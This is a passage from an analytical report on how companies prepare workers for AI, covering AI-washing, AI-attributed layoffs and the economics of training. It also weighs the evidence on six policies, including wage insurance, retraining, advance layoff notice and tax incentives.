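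A firm that retrains workers may train only a few of them. Among firms that used AI, the median share of workers using it was 17 percent in services and 7 percent in manufacturing. The New York Fed also found that most of the training was meant to help people do their current jobs, with lessons on chatbots, automating routine tasks and checking AI's output. These firms were doing little to prepare people to change jobs, which is the other part of AI workforce readiness.

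Larger companies show a similar pattern. Just Capital's *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) covers 103 senior leaders at companies with at least 500 employees. Apart from AI training, few of their companies were taking the measures the survey listed to support displaced workers, such as early warning of layoffs, career counseling or a shared retraining fund. Just Capital argues that companies haven't needed these measures yet, because only 9 percent of the leaders reported significant job cuts from AI. That is a fair reason not to have paid for career counseling, but a weaker one for having no plan, since a company has to prepare before it cuts jobs. With 103 respondents, the margin of error would be almost 10 points even for a random sample, so only large differences in this survey are meaningful.

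### Exaggerating the use of AI

Enforcement cases are the clearest proof that companies have engaged in AI-washing. On March 18, 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) acted against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for overstating their use of AI in giving advice. *Caught up in the AI rat race* (Ju, 2025) cites these cases as part of an SEC crackdown. But cases are a poor measure of how common AI-washing is, because regulators need a claim specific enough to be false, and a label like "AI-first" contains almost nothing that a court could test.

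Ju, an accounting researcher at the University of Kentucky, looked for exaggeration among public companies more generally. Ju used annual reports or earnings calls to measure how much each company talked about AI investments it had already made, and LinkedIn data to find what share of its employees had AI skills. Ju then ranked each company from 1 to 10 among its peers on both measures and subtracted the staff rank from the talk rank. A company that ranked 9 for talk and 3 for staff would score +6, which suggests AI-washing. A negative score suggests what Ju calls AI hushing, or saying less than the company is doing.

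Companies' talk about AI was almost unrelated to how many AI specialists they employed. Companies also exaggerated more when rivals' spending on research and development was high relative to their own. To test whether this pressure was the cause, Ju used state tax credits that encouraged rivals in other states to spend more on research but didn't directly affect the company. Companies still exaggerated more when the credits increased the pressure from rivals. The effect was modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in pressure raised the washing score by about 15 percent of a standard deviation.

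This supports the Milken-Harris poll's finding that 85 percent of leaders felt pressure to appear further along with AI. It can't confirm the belief, held by 81 percent, that most companies in their industry would be caught AI-washing, because Ju's scores only compare companies with each other. If every company doubled its claims about AI, the ranks would stay the same.

An earlier measure by Barrios and colleagues, which Ju describes, classifies a company as an AI-washer if it is in the top third for AI talk and the bottom third for AI staff. If talk and staffing were unrelated, about one company in nine would count as one by chance. Both measures also depend on a company's own specialists, so a retailer that buys good AI software from a supplier could look like an AI-washer.

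Companies can profit from exaggerating their use of AI. Ju found that companies with the highest washing scores later had lower stock returns than those with the lowest, which suggests that investors had at first believed too much of what those companies claimed. In *Companies are hyping AI the same way they talked up sustainability* (2026), the business scholar Dhanorkar cites the shoe company Allbirds, whose share price rose 600 percent after it vaguely announced in April 2026 that it would turn to AI. Dhanorkar argues that AI-washing will remain a rational strategy as long as the gains exceed the likely penalties. The Federal Trade Commission started a campaign against deceptive AI claims in 2024, but the Trump administration has partly scaled it back.

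Executives' survey answers may also be inflated. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared estimates of AI adoption from late 2025. In Census Bureau data, 18 percent of firms used AI, while in an Atlanta Fed survey of executives, firms employing 78 percent of the workforce did. Part of the gap arises because large firms adopt AI more often and employ more people. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that weighting the Census Bureau data by employment raised the figure only to 32 percent, which leaves 46 of the 60 points unexplained. According to TechInformed, the Federal Reserve's possible reasons include differently worded questions, what counts as meaningful use, and social desirability bias, which is people's tendency to give answers that make them look good. The Census Bureau figure also has a weakness, since only about 10 percent of the businesses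 approached responded, according to Bonney and colleagues.

Firms' forecasts of their own AI use are more reassuring. In June 2024, 45 percent of firms surveyed by the Richmond Fed expected to automate tasks with AI by 2026. *Firms and Artificial Intelligence* (Kosakow and Waddell, 2026) reports that about 40 percent were using it to automate repetitive tasks in December 2025, though the questions and the firms had changed somewhat. National forecasts have become more realistic, according to TechInformed's report on a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. Firms overestimated the growth of their AI use in 2023, but in late 2025 just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and about 21 percent were doing so by the second quarter of 2026. Most of these firms are much smaller than those in the Milken-Harris poll, but the results still suggest that companies exaggerate mainly in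 front of investors and customers.

### Blaming AI for layoffs

A company can also mislead people by blaming AI for layoffs it would have made anyway. This is different from claiming to use advanced AI, since a company that really does use AI widely might still blame it for cuts caused by weak sales.

Employers have become much more willing to cite AI in public. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 announced US job cuts that employers attributed to AI between January and November 2026, which was 21 percent of all the cuts it counted. In the same months of 2025, it counted 54,694 cuts attributed to AI, according to Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*.

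New York's official record looks completely different. Since March 2025, the state's form for reporting mass layoffs has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and employers who tick it are asked to name the technology. In the first year or so, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box, according to the National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). They included Amazon and Goldman Sachs, according to Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*. In December, Giella reported still no such notices, though this may rest on the same count.

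Chance is unlikely to explain why none of the 160 companies ticked the box. If each company had a 2 percent chance of needing to tick it, and all answered correctly, the probability that none would tick it is 0.98¹⁶⁰, or about 4 percent. So either automation contributed to very few of these mass layoffs, or some companies wrongly left the box blank.

Employers could have several innocent reasons to leave New York's checkbox on AI-related layoffs blank. National Law Review points out that the state added the question without changing the law behind it, so employers may not know whether they have to answer, though the lawyers Gutstein and Uddin (2025) call the checkbox mandatory in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*. Employers may also wonder whether their AI software counts as automation, or whether AI has to be the only cause of the layoffs.

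Many job losses never appear on the form. An employer generally has to file for a mass layoff only if it affects at least 250 full-time workers, or at least 25 who make up a third of the workers at the site. In July 2026, a nurses' union said a Bronx hospital had replaced 12 nurses with AI, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). That is too few to require a filing, and a company that stops hiring graduates doesn't have to file either.

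Companies also have different incentives in the two settings. An announcement that AI has made staff unnecessary can impress investors, while the same statement on a government form may attract attention from regulators, unions and reporters. In surveys where firms have less reason to manage their image, the results fall between the two. The New York Fed's figure was 4 percent, and Bonney and colleagues found AI-related decreases in employment at only 2 percent of firms nationally. These are shares of firms, while Challenger's 21 percent is a share of job cuts, so a few large employers could account for much of the difference. The evidence shows that at least some companies give different accounts to different audiences, but not which account is usually closer to the truth.

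### Who gains when a company pays for training

Even an honest, well-run company may neglect training. The economist Gary Becker explained why in *Human Capital* (1964). Specific training, such as learning a company's own stock system, is useful only to that company, while general training is useful to many employers. Most AI training is general, since someone who learns to check a chatbot's output can use that skill at other companies.

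Suppose a general course raises what a worker produces by $1,500 a year. If employers compete freely for workers, another will offer the worker almost $1,500 more, and the current employer has to match it or lose the worker. The worker gets the whole gain either way, so the company has no reason to pay for the course. Becker concluded that workers would pay for general training themselves, often by accepting lower wages while they learned.

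The New York Fed's survey of workers suggests that lowering pay in exchange for training works only for some people. The Fed asked workers without access to AI training how much of their salary they would give up for an identical job that offered it. The average was 11.4 percent, but 61 percent would give up nothing. Workers without a degree would give up a larger share than graduates would, but many of them probably can't afford to, and a minimum wage limits how far an employer can lower pay.

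Some firms pay for general training anyway. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke explained this in *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998) and later papers by dropping the assumption that employers compete freely for workers. Changing jobs takes time and effort, and an employer knows which of its workers are good while other employers have to guess. A trained worker may therefore be worth 2,000 more to a company but receive only 500 more in pay. The company keeps 1,500, which can cover the cost of a course. Union agreements and minimum wages can have the same effect by narrowing the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers.

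Acemoglu and Pischke also showed that either a low or a high level of training can sustain itself in a country. Where workers change jobs often, employers expect to lose them and train few. Employers train more where workers tend to stay, as in Germany with its apprenticeships.

The remaining problem is that a worker's next employer also gains from the training. Suppose there are two identical firms. Training costs 1,000 per worker and yields 1,500, net of any pay rise, to whichever firm then employs the worker. Forty percent of each firm's workers move to the other firm. The table shows what one firm gains per worker.

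| | Other firm trains | Other firm doesn't train |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm trains** | 1,500 − 1,000 = **500** | 0.6 × 1,500 − 1,000 = **−100** |
| **This firm doesn't train** | 0.4 × 1,500 = **600** | **0** |

If the other firm trains, this firm gets 600 by not training and 500 by training. If the other firm doesn't train, this firm gets 0 by not training and loses 100 by training. Either way, it is 100 better off not training. The other firm faces the same choice, so neither trains and both get 0, although both would get 500 if they trained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

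More generally, if training costs *c*, yields *y* and a share *s* of workers leave, a firm that trains changes its own result by

(1 − *s*)*y* − *c*.

In the example, this is 0.6 × 1,500 − 1,000 = −100. Training would pay for itself if fewer than a third of workers left, or if it cost less than 900.

In the Milken-Harris poll, 88 percent of leaders agreed that individual companies can't solve AI workforce readiness alone, and most supported policies their companies had not joined. An honest manager in the example would do the same. Each firm would vote for a law that made both of them train, because it would gain 500, but would refuse to train until the law passed.

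In this example, a subsidy of more than 100 per worker would be enough to persuade the firm to train. The firm could instead require workers who leave to repay part of the training cost. If each repaid 250, the firm would recover 100 per worker trained and break even. Such clauses can trap people in bad jobs. New York will restrict many of them from December 19, 2026, according to WilmerHale's *New York Employment Law Developments to Watch* (2026).

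Training may also persuade people to stay. Workers who already had access to AI training told the New York Fed that they would need an average raise of 24.2 percent (median 15 percent) to take an identical job without it. People often exaggerate when answering hypothetical questions, and someone who has finished a course may value the next one less. But if training reduced the share who leave from 40 to 30 percent, the firm in the example would gain 50 by training alone.

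### Walmart and IBM

The Google AI certificate that Walmart offers its staff is general training because other employers can recognize it, so Becker's theory implies that Walmart shouldn't pay much for it.

The price may explain why Walmart offers the certificate. Google gives it free to small businesses in the United States, presumably because people who learn to use AI may become customers. If Google also charges large employers little, the main cost to Walmart is working time, and the formula favors training even if many workers leave. Judging how much Walmart has invested would require figures on how many employees finished the course and whether they were paid for the time.

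By tripling entry-level hiring, IBM also takes the risk that competitors could hire those workers away. The size of that risk depends on how many people IBM hired before, and the number hired doesn't show how well the company trains them.

Lisa Gevelber, the Google executive who promotes the certificate, said on the Milken Institute panel that 70 percent of managers consider AI an essential skill for hiring, but that employers don't do enough to teach it. If that is right, many employers are trying to have another firm pay for the training (the bottom-left corner of the table above).

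### Rival explanations

The theory of general training works best for expensive courses that teach widely useful skills. It can't explain why so few employees have heard a clear plan for AI, because telling them costs little and gives them no skill to take to another employer. A company might keep quiet because it has no plan, or because it fears that its best people will leave if they hear that jobs will be cut.

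**Corporate leaders may express support for workers without being deeply committed to it.** In Just Capital's *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025), about three-quarters of corporate leaders planned to provide AI training. But when they divided up the profits they expected from AI, they gave 15 percent to training workers, 30 percent to R&D and 28 percent to shareholders. One would expect that ranking if their support for workers were shallow. Still, a company that made $100 million in profit from AI and actually spent $15 million of it on training would be doing a lot.

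**Shareholders may want quick results.** Training costs money now and pays off later, perhaps after the chief executive has left. But investors surveyed for Just Capital in January 2026 rated spending on the workforce almost as highly as R&D and returns to shareholders, while corporate leaders rated those two far above everything else. Either the leaders misjudge what their investors want, or investors are also more generous in surveys than when they trade. The jump in Allbirds' share price makes the second explanation plausible.

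**Unfamiliarity with AI is not a good explanation for why leaders hold back on preparing workers for it.** In the Milken-Harris poll, 80 percent of leaders said their company was still figuring AI out. But Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports that 51 percent of leaders used AI frequently in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 26 percent of employees who don't manage anyone. Leaders were also more likely to report an extremely positive effect on their productivity, at 21 percent compared with 13 percent. Executives who find AI easy and useful in their own work may assume that everyone else will pick it up without help.

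**Some measures depend on government.** The lack of public programs to join probably explains some of the low participation in the six policies, but it does not excuse employers from training staff or warning them about job cuts.

**Many companies may not need to do much yet.** Most firms in the Census Bureau's data don't use AI in any business function, and few have cut jobs because of it. This is a good explanation of why small firms hold back, but it doesn't fit well with the very large companies in the Milken-Harris poll, where nearly all leaders called readiness a top-three priority.

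More than one of these explanations is probably true, and they have different remedies. For example, a subsidy would help with the problem in the first row below but would not help a company whose managers have no plan.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Competitors hire trained workers away | Similar firms train less where staff turnover is higher, and mainly cut back on costly general courses |
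| Support costs nothing to express | Leaders' support drops sharply when a randomly chosen half of them see what each policy would cost their company |
| Pressure from shareholders | Listed companies train less than similar private ones and cut training when they are about to miss profit targets |
| Leaders' limited understanding | Companies that teach a random group of managers about AI see more training and clearer plans in those managers' teams |
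| Measures need a government | Participation is low for wage insurance and portable benefits but high for advance notice |
| Little need so far | Training rises soon after a company starts using AI or expects to cut jobs |

Researchers can't rely on simple correlations for these tests. Gallup found that 78 percent of employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI used it frequently, compared with 44 percent of other employees in organizations that had adopted AI. Managers' support may encourage people to use AI, but managers may also be more supportive where AI is already useful.

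New York's new limits on repayment clauses could provide a better test. If companies limit training because they fear losing trained workers, New York employers that relied on these clauses should cut back on expensive general courses after December 19, while similar employers in neighboring states should not. If training doesn't change, that fear is probably not the main obstacle.

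## Whether the policies in the poll work

Economists have tested some of the six policies in the Milken-Harris poll on tens of thousands of people but have barely tested others. Most of the tests involved workers who were badly paid or had lost jobs to foreign competition or recessions. AI has not yet displaced enough people in one place for anyone to evaluate a program on them, so predictions about how the policies would help them have to rely on these earlier results, some of which apply better than others.

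### Wage insurance

The federal government ran a wage insurance program for years, although many of the people it covered never heard of it. It was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which helped workers who lost jobs because of foreign trade from 1962 to 2022. TAA mostly offered retraining and extended unemployment benefits, and workers had to train to keep the benefits. Workers aged 50 and over could choose wage insurance instead. If they took a job that paid less than their old one, the government paid them up to half of the difference for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000 in total. Workers whose new job paid more than $50,000 were not eligible.

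A worker who earned $50,000 and finds a new job at $40,000 receives half of the gap, or $5,000 a year. This brings the worker's income to $45,000 a year for two years, and it is $40,000 after that. The table applies the same rules to other salaries.

| Old salary | New salary | Half the gap, per year | Total paid over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48,000 | $44,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| $50,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
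| $60,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 (the cap) |
| $110,000 | $60,000 | $25,000 | Nothing (new salary too high) |

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used the age limit to measure the program's effect. Someone laid off shortly before turning 50 should be much like someone laid off shortly after, except that the older worker can claim wage insurance. If employment jumps at that age, the program is the likely reason. But disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work and would hide part of the benefit. To correct for this, they measured the change in employment at 50 among workers whose TAA petitions the Labor Department had denied, and subtracted it. Their data covered 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms.

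In the two years after the layoff, eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job than workers just under the age limit. The difference had faded to zero after four years, but by then the eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more, not counting the payments themselves. The younger workers earned $68,630 in the same period, so the gain was about 26 percent. They could still get free retraining and long unemployment benefits, which makes this a more demanding comparison than one with people who got no help.

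The program seems to have paid for itself. Hyman and colleagues estimate that payments cost about $2,970 per eligible worker, including those who never claimed, and administration cost $149. The government got back $10,818 in extra income tax and lower unemployment benefits, a net gain of roughly $7,700 per worker. Slightly over half of the $10,818 came from lower unemployment benefits, which TAA paid for much longer than the usual 26 weeks. A worker who lost a job to AI would normally get benefits for only 26 weeks, so the government would save less, but the extra tax alone would still roughly cover the program's cost.

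The study found no evidence that wage insurance lowered pay in workers' new jobs, despite the objection that it pays people to settle for bad ones. This is probably because employers offer less to people who have been out of work for a long time, so workers who quickly accept a modest offer avoid worse ones later. Eligible workers were no more likely than others to change industry, although supporters had hoped the payments would move people into growing industries.

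Programs abroad did less well. Canada offered randomly chosen workers in five cities 75 percent of the gap between their old and new pay if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. Few claimed the money, and the effects were modest. In the American program, more than 30 percent of the eligible workers who found jobs took longer than 26 weeks, so a deadline like Canada's would have excluded many of them. Germany required workers to apply before they started the new job, and few did.

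Results would probably be similar for workers displaced by AI, because TAA covered service companies as well as factories, and its wage insurance worked about equally well for people with different levels of education and in places with high and low unemployment. But the old limits would be a problem. Kornbluh and Rodney point out in their article on the poll that AI most affects white-collar work such as law, finance and software. Many people in those jobs could take a large pay cut and still earn more than the $50,000 limit.

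Wage insurance also can't help graduates who haven't been hired, because they have no lost earnings to replace. In Senate testimony, the economist Liya Palagashvili said the clearest evidence of potential concern about AI was among younger workers entering highly exposed occupations.

Officials would also have to decide who qualifies. TAA investigators had to judge whether trade had caused each layoff, and could not easily separate the effects of trade from those of automation. The effects of AI would be at least as hard to isolate, since no employer had ticked the automation box on New York's layoff form. Covering every displaced worker would avoid the problem but cost more. At TAA's average cost per eligible worker, making a million workers eligible would cost about $3 billion before any savings.

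A program that large might also work less well. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible under TAA, too few for employers to notice. If most job applicants had wage insurance, employers might offer lower pay and let the government make up part of the difference. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers support for laid-off workers under several long-term scenarios and calls the size and timing of AI's effects highly uncertain. Wage insurance suits that uncertainty fairly well, because the government pays only if people lose their jobs and take lower-paying ones.

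### Community college and retraining

The results of publicly funded training depend heavily on the type of training. The largest test covered the Workforce Investment Act (WIA), the federal job training law that Congress replaced in 2014. Its programs for adults and laid-off workers served about 7 million job seekers for about $1.8 billion, according to Mathematica, the research firm that led the evaluation. That is about $260 per person, so most people got much less than a course.

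From November 2011 to April 2013, the evaluators randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers at over 200 job centers to one of three groups. The first could use only basic services, such as job listings. The second could also get one-on-one help from staff, known as intensive services. The third could get both and apply for money for training.

The one-on-one help raised earnings. Adding the offer of training money did not raise them further within 30 months. This does not quite show that training fails, because many people without access to WIA money found training elsewhere. Suppose the offer increased the share of people who trained by 10 percentage points, and each of those extra trainees gained $3,000 a year. The average for the whole group would rise by only $300, which a study could easily miss. Wilson (2019), in *Understanding the New Evaluation of WIA*, argues that the study does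 not show whether training in vocational skills works. Wilson was writing for the National Skills Coalition, which campaigns for such training, but the statistical point is sound.

Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017), in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, note that the results might have been different in a stronger economy or with more funding. They still expected the findings to apply under the law that replaced WIA.

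Training tied to a particular industry has done far better. Lawrence Katz and co-authors reviewed randomized trials of these programs in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) and found earnings gains of a little over a tenth to a third or more. WorkAdvance, Year Up and Project QUEST, three of the best known, choose an industry with good jobs, screen applicants, teach skills that local employers want, and help with practical and personal problems. Katz and co-authors concluded that participants earned more mainly because they got into better-paid occupations, and only partly because more of them worked.

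*Credentials appendix* (2026), from the education advocacy group All4Ed, puts the largest earnings gains at $2,000 a quarter, lasting 7 to 11 years. The programs cost about $10,000 more than an ordinary community college credential, so at that rate a graduate would earn back the difference in five quarters. But these are the best programs, which the document calls "little gems", and no one has shown that a government can run hundreds of them equally well. In a 2022 study for the Labor Department, Laura Peck and colleagues pooled 46 evaluations of the broader family of "career pathways" programs. On average, the programs helped people earn credentials and enter the intended industry but did not meaningfully raise their earnings in the longer run.

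The evaluators randomized only people who had passed the screening. The gains are real for those people, but a program open to everyone who loses a job would also take less prepared and less motivated students, who might gain less. AI may also change which industries are safe to train people for. Year Up has placed many of its students in IT support and financial operations, where AI can now do much of the work.

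#### Retraining workers exposed to AI

The study closest to the poll's question is *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), by Benjamin Hyman, who also worked on the wage insurance study, and three co-authors. They used records of 1.6 million periods of federally funded training between 2012 and 2023, and compared trainees with similar people who had received only help with job search. Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI gained from training, but about 25 percent less than trainees from less exposed occupations.

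Exposed workers who trained for jobs that use AI heavily gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training. The researchers estimate that in 25 to 40 percent of occupations, workers could raise their pay by moving into more AI-intensive work. These findings cast some doubt on programs that treat AI skills as the natural remedy for AI job losses.

The trainees were not randomly assigned, so they may have been more determined than the people they were compared with. Most of them also trained before ChatGPT existed. The positive returns came mostly from recent years when employers were short of workers, whereas WIA's evaluators enrolled people in a weak economy. If training works best when workers are scarce, it will help least in a slump caused by AI, when the most people would need it.

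#### Free tuition for adults

The evidence on government-funded community college, which the poll asked about, is weaker than the evidence on industry programs. Tennessee has offered it to adults since 2018. *Tennessee Reconnect Grant Evaluation* (Veach, 2026), a report for the state's comptroller, describes the program as a "last-dollar" grant, which pays whatever tuition and mandatory fees remain after federal aid and other grants. The state lottery funds it. The grant doesn't cover textbooks, online course fees, nursing exams or living costs, and administrators at 11 of the 13 colleges reported that students often misunderstood what it covered.

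Between 2018 and 2023, Tennessee paid nearly $132 million in grants to 34,400 students, or about $3,800 each. Forty percent of them had earned a degree or certificate by the summer of 2024, compared with 30 percent of students of similar age without a grant. If the grants caused the whole 10-point difference, they produced about 3,440 additional graduates at about $38,000 each.

The grant probably caused less than that. Veach found only a weak correlation between the grant and earning a credential after allowing for the credits students already had. The comparison also favors grant recipients because the other group includes people who took too few classes to qualify and would finish more slowly anyway. In addition, a fifth of the recipients started college with their tuition fully covered by other aid and received the grant only later, which means they had stayed enrolled long enough to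 need it. When Veach counts everyone who qualified, including those who never needed the money, only 28 percent earned a certificate or associate degree.

The evaluation doesn't track earnings, so it can't show whether graduates got better jobs. Forty-four percent of the credentials were in liberal arts and sciences, which are often a step toward a four-year degree. Fourteen percent were in nursing, one of the jobs Kornbluh and Rodney want the government to subsidize training for.

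More than 94,000 students had enrolled in a similar program in Michigan by June 2026, according to the State of Michigan's *Gov. Whitmer, MiLEAP Recognize Michigan Reconnect Class of 2026 Graduates* (2026). The Upjohn Institute's *Michigan Reconnect program putting adults back on the path to a degree* (2025) reports that more than half of the applicants already had college credits, and nearly a third had at least a full year's worth. So these programs may be best at helping people finish studies they had already started, which is useful but isn't the same as moving a displaced accountant into another line of work.

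That accountant couldn't use the Tennessee grant anyway, because it excludes anyone who already has an associate or bachelor's degree. The rule suits a program meant to produce more graduates, but makes much less sense as a response to AI, which threatens many jobs that graduates hold.

The Milken Institute has proposed taking the idea nationwide. Smith's *New Pathways* examines a "Second Chance" program that would help adults earn certificates and associate degrees at public community colleges, using the experience of Tennessee and Michigan. Those states provide a good deal of evidence on enrollment and administration, but little so far on pay.

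Money for tuition may not be the main constraint. Donald Howard of the Irvine Foundation, which funds programs for low-income workers in California, said on the Milken Institute conference panel that the state's public training system often prepares people for jobs of the past, and that by some estimates it needs four times its current funding. In Tennessee, 85 percent of the 2023 applicants planned to work while they studied, and 57 percent had dependents. Of the students there who had contact with a state-funded adviser, 55 percent were still enrolled or had graduated two years later, compared with 44 percent of those who did not. More motivated students may have sought out the advisers, but the result fits the randomized evidence from WIA, where personal help was what worked.

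### Advance notice

Federal law already requires notice of large layoffs, whatever their cause. Under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988, companies with at least 100 full-time employees must give 60 days' written notice if they close a site or unit and at least 50 people lose their jobs. They must also give notice of a mass layoff, defined as laying off, within 30 days, at least 500 people at one site or at least 50 who make up a third or more of its workforce.

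These thresholds exclude many layoffs. A company that lays off 200 of the 900 people at an office doesn't have to warn them, because 200 is less than a third of 900 and less than 500. It would have to warn them if it laid off 300. Companies can't avoid the law by splitting one layoff into several small ones within 90 days, but they can let people leave and not replace them. The law also makes exceptions, such as for events the company could not reasonably have foreseen.

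Employers bear the cost, mostly by paying workers they would otherwise have laid off sooner. For someone on $50,000 a year, 60 days' pay comes to about $8,200, though the company still gets some work in return. A company that breaks the law may owe each worker up to 60 days' pay plus benefits. But no federal agency enforces the WARN Act, so workers have to sue. In 2003, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated that employers had given notice in only about a third of the layoffs and closures that seemed to require it.

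The best evidence that notice helps comes from Sweden, where many workers are entitled to longer notice once they turn 55. *Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search, and Efficiency*, by Jonas Cederlöf and co-authors, compares people just above and just below that age. As in the American study of wage insurance, the two groups should otherwise be alike. Those entitled to longer notice spent less time out of work and found better-paid jobs. They could search while still employed, so they avoided the worse offers that come with long unemployment. People under notice produce less, but the researchers estimated that the gains from better job matches were larger than this loss.

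Older Swedish workers with months of notice are not very similar to 30-year-old Americans with 60 days. However, how notice helps has little to do with the reason for the layoff. It should help a translator replaced by software about as much as a machinist whose factory has closed, as long as other employers are hiring for work that the person can do. If every translation agency is adopting the same software, two more months of looking for a translation job won't help much. The translator might then benefit more from using the notice period to start retraining.

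The policy in the poll would apply to AI-related workforce changes, which could include much smaller cuts than the WARN Act covers. It would also give employers a reason to attribute layoffs to something other than AI. Lowering the WARN Act's thresholds for all layoffs would cover many of the same cases without disputes over whether AI caused them.

### Tax incentives for training

American tax law already favors some training. Companies can deduct what they spend on it as a business expense, and can generally give each employee up to $5,250 a year in educational assistance tax-free. Training that qualifies someone for a new occupation gets less favorable treatment than training for their current job, which is odd when people may have to change occupations. Palagashvili discussed such tax barriers in the Senate testimony.

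A new credit would go further by returning part of the cost to the company, with taxpayers making up the difference. The trouble is that companies would also claim it for training that they would have provided anyway. Suppose a credit pays $1,000 per trained worker. A company that would have trained 80 people now trains 100, so the government pays $100,000 for 20 additional trainees, or $5,000 each. In general, the cost per additional trainee is

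credit per trainee ÷ share of trainees who are additional.

At 20 percent the cost is five times the credit, and at 5 percent it is twenty times.

Two European studies suggest that the share is often low. Dutch employers could claim an extra tax deduction for training employees aged 40 or over. *Evaluating the Effect of Tax Deductions on Training* (2004), by Edwin Leuven and Hessel Oosterbeek, found that workers just over 40 were 15 to 20 percent more likely to get training than those just under 40. It concluded that this was mainly because employers had postponed training for people about to turn 40, so the deduction affected when people trained more than whether they did.

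In Britain, the government offered employers free or subsidized courses for low-skilled staff and compensation for lost working time. In a 2011 study, Laura Abramovsky and co-authors compared areas with and without this offer and found no clear increase in training. Direct subsidies like these should be at least as attractive to a company as a tax break.

Neither study involved layoffs, so the usual doubt about applying evidence from factories doesn't arise. Whether a credit would do more to increase AI training depends on which training it covers. The New York Fed's business survey found that the training companies most often provide already is in using a chatbot for one's current job, so a credit for that would mostly be a windfall. Few companies train staff for a different occupation, so a credit limited to that would pay for less existing training but also attract fewer claims. Congress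 could instead pay only for spending above a company's past level, which would reduce the windfall but require more paperwork.

### Portable benefits

In most portable benefits plans, each worker has an account that companies pay into in proportion to the work done. The money can go toward health insurance, retirement or time off, depending on the rules. The plans are mainly for contractors and gig workers, who usually get no benefits from the companies they work for.

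States have tried portable accounts on a small scale. In a Pennsylvania pilot that began in 2024, the delivery company DoorDash paid an amount equal to 4 percent of eligible couriers' earnings before tips into such accounts. A courier who earned $15,000 would get $600. Individual health coverage through an employer cost more than $9,000 in 2025, so $600 would pay for less than a month of it.

Most of the other state efforts are laws that allow companies to contribute but don't require it. Americans for Prosperity's *States Lead the Way on Portable Benefits and Flexible Work* (2026), from a group that campaigns for these laws, lists five more states that advanced them in 2026. Such laws cost the state little, but they can't do much for workers whose companies choose not to contribute. Reports from the pilots can show how many people opened accounts and how much money went in. Finding out whether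 accounts help people through a job loss would require comparing workers who were offered one with similar workers who weren't, and no state pilot appears to have done this.

The problem that portable benefits are meant to solve is better documented. In a 1994 study, the economist Brigitte Madrian estimated that employer health insurance reduced voluntary job changes by about a quarter, because people feared losing their coverage. That suggests portable health insurance would help people leave a declining occupation before it collapses. But the effect is probably smaller today, because the Affordable Care Act has made it easier to buy insurance without an employer. An account holding a few hundred dollars would do little to reduce it further.

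Unlike wage insurance, this policy doesn't depend on anyone losing a job to AI. It would matter more if AI pushed people into working for themselves. According to Palagashvili, solo self-employment has been rising in fields exposed to AI. The figures are descriptive, so they don't show that AI caused the rise. Even if it did, some people may be using AI to start businesses they couldn't have run alone before, rather than being pushed into self-employment.

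### AI workforce impact assessments

Companies would pay for these assessments themselves, and workers or regulators might get to see the results. Nobody appears to have evaluated a mandatory assessment of this kind.

The closest requirement with a track record is probably New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by race and sex, and must publish a summary of the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites. They found 18 audits and 13 of the notices the law requires for job applicants.

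The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, which applies only to tools that largely replace human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignored the law. A law on workforce assessments would have the same weakness if companies could decide for themselves whether a new system counted as AI or affected jobs.

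A workforce assessment would also be harder to do well than a bias audit. An auditor calculates selection rates from decisions that a tool has already made, while a workforce assessment is a forecast. Companies are not very good at such forecasts. In the New York Fed's surveys, far fewer service firms reported layoffs because of AI than had expected them. Even an honest company could predict large layoffs and then make none, or make large layoffs that it hadn't predicted.

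Assessments might still be worthwhile if they made managers plan. Few of the employees Gallup surveyed had heard a clear plan for AI, and managers who had to write down which jobs will change would at least have something to tell their staff. A state could test this by requiring assessments at a randomly chosen half of its agencies, then comparing how many staff in each half were retrained, moved or laid off.

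### The evidence compared with the policies' popularity

The table ranks the six policies by how strong the evidence is that they help workers. Researchers have studied tax incentives more closely than portable benefits, but the results were poor, so tax incentives rank lower.

| Rank | Policy | Best evidence | How far it carries over to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wage insurance | US study using an age limit: earnings up about 26% over four years, at no net cost to the government | Well for older workers on middling pay, poorly for high earners and new graduates |
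| 2 | Advance notice | Swedish study using an age limit: less time out of work and better-paid jobs | Fairly well for people who are laid off, if other employers are hiring |
| 3 | Community college training | Weak correlation with earning a credential in Tennessee, no earnings data | Poorly where the rules exclude graduates |
| 4 | Portable benefits | Small pilots, older research on health insurance and job changes | Unclear |
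| 5 | Tax incentives | Dutch and British studies that found little additional training | Fairly well, which is discouraging |
| 6 | Impact assessments | None, and few published results under a similar law | Unclear |

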